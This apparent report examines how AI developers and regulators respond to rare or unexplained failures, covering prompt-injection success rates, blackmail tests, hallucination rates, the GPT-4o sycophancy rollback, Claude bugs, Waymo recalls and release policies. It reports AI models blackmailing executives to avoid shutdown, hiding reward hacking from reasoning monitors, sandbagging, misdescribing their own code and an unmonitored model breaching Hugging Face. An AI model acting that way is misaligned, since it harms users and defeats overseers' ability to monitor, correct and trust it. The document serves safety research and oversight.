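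*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In tests by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The results are tentative and came from a few days' work, but they suggest that some of the improvement may be limited to situations that look like traps.

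The number of attempts can matter even more. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. A customer who meets one random attack faces a risk of roughly 4.7%, while the risk for a company with a persistent attacker is closer to 63%.

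Finally, developers often have another AI model decide what counts as a success. If such a judge reviewed the coding agent's 2,000 test runs and wrongly reported a deletion in 1% of the good ones, it would add about 20 false alarms to the six real deletions, and the measured rate would be more than four times too high. A judge that is right 99% of the time may therefore be far too inaccurate for measuring rare failures. The 95% intervals that Lynch and colleagues give do not account for errors by their judge, as they point out.

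Developers can also be too quick to blame the graders. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed the solutions and at first assumed that the graders had bugs, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. A team that had applied a discount for grading errors after the first look would have been wrong, despite having a stated reason. Before applying such a discount, a team needs to check the actual output, not only what the model wrote about it.

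In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that people often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. One system can look safer than another because its testers used weaker prompts, fewer attempts or a stricter judge of what counts as a successful attack. So a release committee that is told only that 5% of attacks succeeded learns very little about how safe the system is.

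Attack success rates are still useful for some decisions. If a single successful attack could help someone build a biological weapon, whether a determined attacker can succeed matters more than how often an average customer would. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with public contests that paid people to break its biological-weapons safeguards. The company set out to judge the two by how substantial their findings were, which is a sensible way to judge a search for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate a failure rate.

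### Blackmail and wrong answers

The failure rate from Anthropic's blackmail tests is probably the most famous in AI safety. Factual errors are a much more ordinary failure, and comparing the two helps to show whether the attention a failure gets depends on its having an explanation, its severity or something else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported the first blackmail result, in which Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) then tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

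The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic later attributed most of the behaviour to pre-training, and its newer models did much better on the original tests.

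OpenAI's system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reports that o3 gave made-up answers 33% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The rate for the older model o1 was 16%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right ones as well as more wrong ones. It released o3 while saying that it needed more research to understand the cause.

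The partial explanation, that o3 made more claims, seems to account for less than half of the increase. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, against 47% for o1. If these figures and the error rates are all shares of the same questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%, and about a quarter of o1's answers were wrong. If o3 had answered as many questions as it did but been wrong in the same share of its answers as o1, it would have been wrong on about 23% of the questions. The other 10 percentage points come from o3 being wrong more often when it answered, which the number of claims does not explain.

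In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offered a more general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that standard tests reward guessing, because a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that answers wrongly. OpenAI illustrated this with two small models on another set of factual questions. o4-mini almost always answered and was wrong 75% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and was wrong only 26% of the time. They answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22% respectively. This explains why models invent facts and suggests a remedy, but it does not show why o3 was worse than o1.

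OpenAI also measured factual errors on questions representative of those people ask ChatGPT, which gives a better idea of the error rate in use. According to its GPT-5 system card, 22% of o3's responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with extended reasoning, or 48,000 in every million.

Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a million resembled the blackmail scenario and that the model blackmailed someone in 96% of those sessions. Blackmail would have to be 50,000 times as harmful as a typical major factual error for the two to cause equal expected harm. It could be, because blackmail could ruin someone's life, while users notice many errors or never act on them. But a factual error can also be serious, for example if it is about a drug dose. Given the information available in 2025, it would have been hard to justify giving blackmail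 more weight than factual errors when deciding whether to release an ordinary chatbot.

Blackmail may still have deserved a lot of research. The danger grows if companies give agents more authority, and Lynch and colleagues describe such experiments as early warning signs. They cite a real case in which an agent tried to coerce a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent wrote and published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case makes the artificial scenario seem less far-fetched, though a single case does not show how often agents behave this way.

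The comparison only weakly supports the hypothesis. Blackmail became famous before anyone had established its cause, but the transcripts contained an apparent cause, because the models wrote before acting that they were trying to avoid being shut down. A wrong date in a biography comes with no such explanation. If people overweight failures that have a mechanistic story, confirmed or not, the written motive may have made the blackmail more famous than its drama alone would have.

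A written motive can be misleading when it comes from a single transcript. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it helped mislead the investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In a second, it refused to send them a misleading figure. In a third, it helped at first, then told the founder's lawyer and the investors. Someone who read only one of these transcripts could form a clear but incorrect account of how GPT-5.5 behaves.

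### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn what a model is trying to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Google found that the training changed the reasoning without removing this failure.

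As a result, the model wrote much less about shortcuts but took more of them. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Those percentages are shares of shortcuts, not of tasks, so the number of silent shortcuts grew even faster. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% increase applies to shortcuts themselves:

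| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A team that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement, and one that counted the shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned would have seen a 10% improvement. Only a team that examined the solutions would have seen that the problem had worsened.

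Google had good evidence suggesting that the penalty, not training in general, taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, language about hacking stayed roughly constant. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), where a model under pressure not to write about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Dragan and Popa gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

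This could make the neglect of unexplained failures considerably worse. For example, the coding agent might sometimes write "these two files look the same, so I will remove one" before it deletes the wrong file. The engineers then have an explanation of how the deletions happen, and they take them seriously. Further training might remove the sentence but not the deletions. If the engineers give less weight to failures they cannot explain, the agent will look safer to them even though customers lose as many files as before. They could avoid this mistake by counting the deleted files instead of the suspicious sentences.

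### How far internal explanations can be relied on

Written reasoning may become less useful even without such accidents. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on reading models' internal activity directly. As of December 2026, the company runs monitors on its products that are based on tools for translating this activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

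*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

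However, this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still contain a detail that the model was not representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The tool also helped automated investigators identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, sometimes without access to its training data. It can be very good at suggesting explanations, but someone still has to confirm them.

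Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported a well-confirmed explanation of a failure in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They traced the drop to internal features that detect harm and prompt refusal, which together drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

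Suppressing the feature recovered about 58 of the 67 lost answers, which is strong evidence that the feature was part of the cause. But suppressing it may not be a good fix, since the same feature may also stop the model from helping dangerous people. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

Goel and colleagues also chose this behaviour because it was easy to trigger and measure. Adding one sentence produced a failure about half the time, and they could see at once whether an intervention had worked. The coding agent's engineers have six deletions, no known trigger, and an expected wait of more than 300 runs for the next deletion. Reading the agent's internal activity just before each deletion, with a tool like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, might give them a plausible explanation. To test it as thoroughly as Goel and colleagues tested theirs, they would first need a way to make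 the agent delete the wrong file on demand.

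## What did developers and regulators do when AI failures came to light?

A test report can show that a model fails without recording how anyone responded. More is known about the response in four episodes from 2025 and 2026, because the companies later explained their actions publicly or filed reports with a regulator. In all four, someone had to decide what to do before anyone had established the cause.

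| Episode | First sign | Was its size known? | Was the cause known? | First decision | When a cause emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers were uneasy | No | No | Release the update | Suspected causes by 2 May |
| Claude, August 2025 | Users complained | No | No | Wait about three weeks, then investigate | September |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Users complained | No | No | Investigate | April |
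| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | A count, without freeway mileage | In outline | California bars freeway driving | Still only in outline |

### An uneasy feeling about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well on the company's fixed tests, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, OpenAI doesn't say how many, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them.

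OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. It therefore had to weigh a vague impression against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

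On 2 May OpenAI published an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for earning a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If this is right, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because it measured whether users approved of the model, and the model had learned to win their approval.

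OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The testers' warning included neither a number nor a cause, so we can't tell which of the two would have changed the company's decision. If a test had found dangerous flattery in 2% of conversations, OpenAI might well have delayed the release without knowing the cause. OpenAI neglected an unquantified warning, which is little evidence of how it treats a measured rate.

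The rollback is more informative because OpenAI withdrew the model four days after the release began, when it had at most a suspicion about the cause. That counts against the claim that developers give unexplained failures too little weight, although the decision was easier than many because OpenAI had a working earlier version available.

### Three bugs in Claude

Some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

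From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for missing the problem at first. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the normal replies they rate and to 10% of the replies to misrouted requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 4.7 million rated replies from before the bug appeared and as many from after. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 5.8%, and about 12,500 rated replies from each period would be enough.

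Anthropic had less of an excuse by the end of August. It acknowledges that complaints jumped on 29 August and that its staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its evaluations did not help, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single fault.

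The problem looked much more serious when measured by the share of users affected than by the share of requests. On 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, Anthropic told customers that the misrouting bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of most of the period, but about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted if the requests are independent. These requests were not independent, because the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while most noticed nothing. A company that looked only at the share of requests could easily have dismissed those users' complaints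 as exaggerated.

Another bug is more relevant to the overweighting claim. When Claude writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a fast approximate search picks the most probable ones. On some hardware this search occasionally returned completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on irrelevant details, such as which calculations had run just before or whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

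In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related symptom, which happened to hide this deeper fault. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. They had solved only part of it, and users began to see the hidden fault. The Therac-25's manufacturer was similarly confident in its microswitch repair, with far worse consequences. But engineers often remove old workarounds to keep their code simple, and the removals that go well are not reported.

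Anthropic also withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the search bug on that model. By 12 September it had identified the causes of the reported problems and put mitigations in place for each.

In August, Anthropic discounted complaints for about three weeks, but it did not yet have a failure rate to neglect, because it could calculate the 0.8% figure only after finding the bug. "Normal variation" is still a convenient explanation, because it can account for almost any early complaint, and a team that accepts it has no particular reason to measure anything.

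### Claude Code gets worse again

Anthropic faced a similar problem the following spring, when users reported that Claude Code had become less capable. The company began investigating in early March 2026, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic investigated anyway, which suggests that it does not ignore failures until it can explain them.

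It eventually traced the complaints to three changes to the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Efficiency measure that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The change that lasted longest was the one Anthropic understood best. The company had deliberately reduced how long the model thought before answering, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much faster answers. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone, and the company restored the old default only after more complaints. Knowing the cause did not lead Anthropic to give the failure extra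 attention, and may even have made the failure easier to tolerate, since the company could regard it as an acceptable tradeoff for speed.

The efficiency measure was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing the reasoning at every turn. As Claude worked, it remembered less and less of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated test. Staff who tried the product rarely saw the fault, because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle and because two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

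The clearest example of a company acting on a measured result involved an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing before release had revealed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction.

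The engineers knew at that point which instruction lowered the score, but the company does not explain how a word limit makes a model write worse code. It acted immediately because it had measured the drop and identified the trigger, even without a known mechanism. But deleting a line of text takes almost no effort, and a company might hesitate much longer over a 3% drop that it could reverse only by retraining a model.

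None of this shows how quickly Anthropic would have acted on the complaints alone. Anthropic had not yet made two of the three changes in early March, so the complaints that prompted the investigation must have come from the reduced reasoning, other problems or bad luck. The company credits its eventual success to users who reported problems through the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Users who could say only that Claude seemed less clever that week were much less helpful, even if they were right. Investigators reasonably start with reproducible reports, but as a result they will probably get to an intermittent failure later than to an equally common one that they can reproduce on demand.

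### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing the incidents the next day, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped all freeway driving the following day, about three weeks before it decided to issue a recall, according to American Bazaar (2026).

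That recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Manufacturers file such recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the construction zone. A car that sees the cones but swerves past them to avoid a truck needs a different repair from one that does not see them. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June.

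After its cars returned to the freeways, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

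California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson for the department calls the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The spokesperson adds that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country.

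On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over how its vehicles handle closed lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Each seems to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one still had no fix at the end of the month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo told the regulator that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents since October had caused a collision or an injury.

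The cars' return to closed lanes on 9 November is moderate evidence against the update made three days earlier. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in the next three days was about 48% if the update did nothing and about 12% if it removed 80% of incidents, so a recurrence was about four times as likely with a useless update as with a good one. This calculation treats the eight incidents as independent, which they may not have been, and counts the three cars as one event because they entered the same closure. The update was also the second repair since June, and, as Littlewood and Wright argued about nuclear software, a failure after a repair should make people less confident in the whole system.

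Waymo had acted at least once before without waiting for a permanent remedy. In spring 2026, it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. By 20 April, it had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, while NHTSA still listed the permanent remedy as under development.

### Did California overreact?

Waymo's overall safety record makes the ban look puzzling. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies Waymo had about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a similar finding from an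 independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. The study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

On one reading, California gave a handful of vivid incidents more weight than data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Nobody was hurt in any of the incidents, but they are easy to picture and retell, and a video of the car trying to pass the police had spread widely online. There can be no such video of crashes that did not happen.

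On the other reading, the mileage data do not measure this hazard. Waymo says on its safety website that its comparison covers only surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and that the human benchmark also excludes freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives between road workers without hitting them. In Autonomous Vehicle International, the statistician Feng Guo argues that a meaningful safety assessment "must be context-specific", accounting for differences between regions, types of road and times of day. By that standard, an 82% reduction on city streets is weak evidence of how safely a car handles a closed freeway lane at night.

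The second reading seems stronger insofar as the ban was narrow. California let Waymo keep running its city service, the part of its operation that is safer than human driving according to the data. The department also had evidence that the problem had recurred after two repairs, which would worry even someone who had never seen the video.

But a rough calculation shows that the first reading isn't easy to rule out. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in 100 seriously injured someone, that would be one serious injury a year. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 220.6 million miles, or about 0.21 fewer per million miles. If the same advantage held on freeways, about 5 million freeway miles a year would prevent one serious-injury crash, offsetting that injury. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter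 of 2026 alone, so at that rate freeways would need to make up only about 2.5% of its driving.

The weak points in this calculation are the one-in-100 guess and the assumption that Waymo's advantage carries over to freeways. Human drivers crash less per mile on freeways, so Waymo has less room to improve on them. Riders who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway may also take one on surface streets instead of switching to a human-driven car. A regulator with Waymo's freeway mileage and a better estimate of how often an incursion ends in a collision could replace most of these guesses, and either figure might reverse the conclusion.

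Even if California overreacted, the case would only partly support the overweighting claim. The department knew what the cars had done and where, but the public recall documents contain only a broad explanation of why. California also acted without waiting for an explanation, which is evidence against the underweighting claim. But as with the grounding of the Boeing 787, the danger was easy to imagine and the regulator could stop it at once.

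### The complaints nobody wrote about

These four episodes are a poor guide to how often companies get such decisions wrong. People complain about AI models all the time, and companies seldom publish a review when a wave of complaints turns out to have no fault behind it. Suppose a developer sees 20 waves of complaints in a year and two reflect real faults. If it waits three weeks before investigating each one, it will save itself some trouble in 18 cases, but outside readers will see only the two published reviews, in which it looks careless.

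Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI now thinks its testers were picking up on something important. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. Ignoring their unease in April 2025 was a serious mistake if they had never voiced such doubts before, but that unease contained almost no information if they had voiced similar doubts about every update. The company has promised to give such impressions more weight, and it will need to track false alarms to decide how much weight they deserve.

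Withdrawing a product also requires stronger evidence than investigating it. An investigation takes some engineers' time, so it can be worth starting even if nine in ten waves of complaints turn out to be unfounded. A rollback removes improvements for every user, and if OpenAI had withdrawn an update each time a few testers disliked its tone, it might have withdrawn several good ones. The three-week wait in August 2025 is therefore harder to defend than a decision to keep a model running while engineers looked into complaints.

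A more serious gap in the record concerns real failures that nobody ever explained. In their published reviews, OpenAI and Anthropic could each tell customers what had probably gone wrong. Anthropic had a particular reason to publish, because some users suspected it of deliberately giving them a worse model to save money, and the three bugs it had identified were a good answer to that suspicion. A company that had searched for a month and found nothing would have much less reason to publish. If developers do neglect unexplained failures, the clearest cases are therefore the least likely to appear in a published review.

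## Do release policies and reporting laws require a cause before a failure counts?

New laws on reporting incidents and AI companies' own release policies set out in advance what will trigger action. The trigger may be a scenario (an account of how a model might do serious harm), an event such as a death or a crash, or a failure rate.

A rule that requires a cause may require someone to show that an AI system contributed to some harm, or to explain why the system failed. An investigator can establish from a coding agent's log that the agent deleted a student's thesis and still not know why it did. None of the rules discussed below requires an explanation of a failure before it counts, though several require a likely link between the system and the harm. The coding agent's six unexplained deletions would still get little attention under most of these rules, because nearly all of them are triggered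 by severe harm and very few by a failure rate.

### Threat scenarios in company policies

Several AI companies have policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies. All of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm and needs new safeguards. These thresholds don't measure how often a model goes wrong.

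OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit causal requirement. OpenAI tests for a dangerous capability before each major release, and prepares safeguards against it, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
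4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing with existing tools and without advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

Three areas currently qualify as "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still seems to use it. In a separate document for regulators published in May 2026, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it applied the existing thresholds to its new model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December 2026,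 so the framework still requires a causal pathway before a risk is tracked.

The condition concerns how a capability could lead to disaster, not how the model works. For cybersecurity, the pathway might be that a model finds an unknown flaw in a power grid's software and an attacker uses it to cut off the electricity. OpenAI does not need to know how the model found the flaw to meet the condition.

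The coding agent's deletions would not be severe enough to count, whether or not anyone could explain them. If each lost file costs a customer $100, two billion deletions would do $200 billion of damage. At a rate of 0.3%, that many deletions would take about 670 billion uses, and this assumes OpenAI would be willing to add up small losses.

The causal requirement matters more for dangers that nobody has described well. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI began tracking less closely whether a model can act for long periods without human direction and whether it can survive and copy itself without help. It explained that its threat models for these abilities, meaning its accounts of how they would lead to harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI therefore gave these risks less scrutiny partly because it lacked a developed account of how they would cause harm, which is close to what the underweighting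 claim predicts.

However, it moved these risks to a list of "Research Categories", for which it promised to develop better threat models and tests. That list also includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If OpenAI cannot get around the sandbagging, it could respond by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. If a model with dangerous capabilities tends to undermine its safeguards, the argument for releasing it may have to hold despite that tendency. Neither response requires knowing why the model behaves this way.

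Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version tied capability levels to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on periodic Risk Reports, which describe how its models might cause a catastrophe, what they can do and what protections exist. The first report covered "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A short list may have the same weakness as a fault tree with missing branches, though the August 2026 report's argument about unnoticed misalignment partly addresses this.

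Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centres on levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. For the first version, in 2024, Google set these levels by working out how a model could contribute to such harm and the least capability it would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2025) later described a wider assessment, in which it searches systematically for risks and explicitly decides whether they are acceptable. That assessment could in principle cover a failure that fits none of the existing scenarios.

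### Harms too severe to wait for

Companies can use scenarios before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its framework that experience with past models is important, but that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. By the rule of three, a company would need about three billion uses without a mass poisoning to establish from experience alone that its model contributes to one in fewer than a billionth of uses. The company would be exposing the public to the danger while measuring it.

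This is a good reason to act on a scenario that has no failure rate, but it doesn't justify requiring a scenario before tracking a risk, as OpenAI does. A company could also treat a failure rate alone as sufficient grounds.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A model that behaved strangely in 1% of runs, with no obvious route to disaster, would have no clear place in it. OpenAI could answer that nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has described. Rules that relied on recognizing dangers as they appeared would also be easy to bend under commercial pressure. OpenAI could also say that the Research Categories provide a place for dangers it does not yet understand, but someone has to name a danger before it can be added to them.

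### When OpenAI could not rule out a danger

OpenAI has sometimes treated uncertainty as a reason for more caution. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. About three weeks later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

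The new monitoring system uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An alert that staff cannot explain should therefore stop the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

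OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The incident shows the danger of letting a forecast of a model's abilities determine whether anyone monitors it. OpenAI's list of risks already included cybersecurity, so the incident does not show that the list was too short.

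In July 2026, OpenAI also described pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. The company then replayed a small set of the situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged those still missed to be low in severity. The test measured whether OpenAI could detect the behaviour, which didn't require knowing its cause.

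### Tests that could not stop a launch

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. Its tests had previously tracked hallucination and deception, mostly without blocking launches. OpenAI also committed to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. Under this promise, the company would not need to know a failure's cause or precise rate to stop a launch.

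The company has since changed how it handles alignment, including through the evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. In August 2026 it was delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. Its guidelines for this documentation cover investigations of misalignment incidents.

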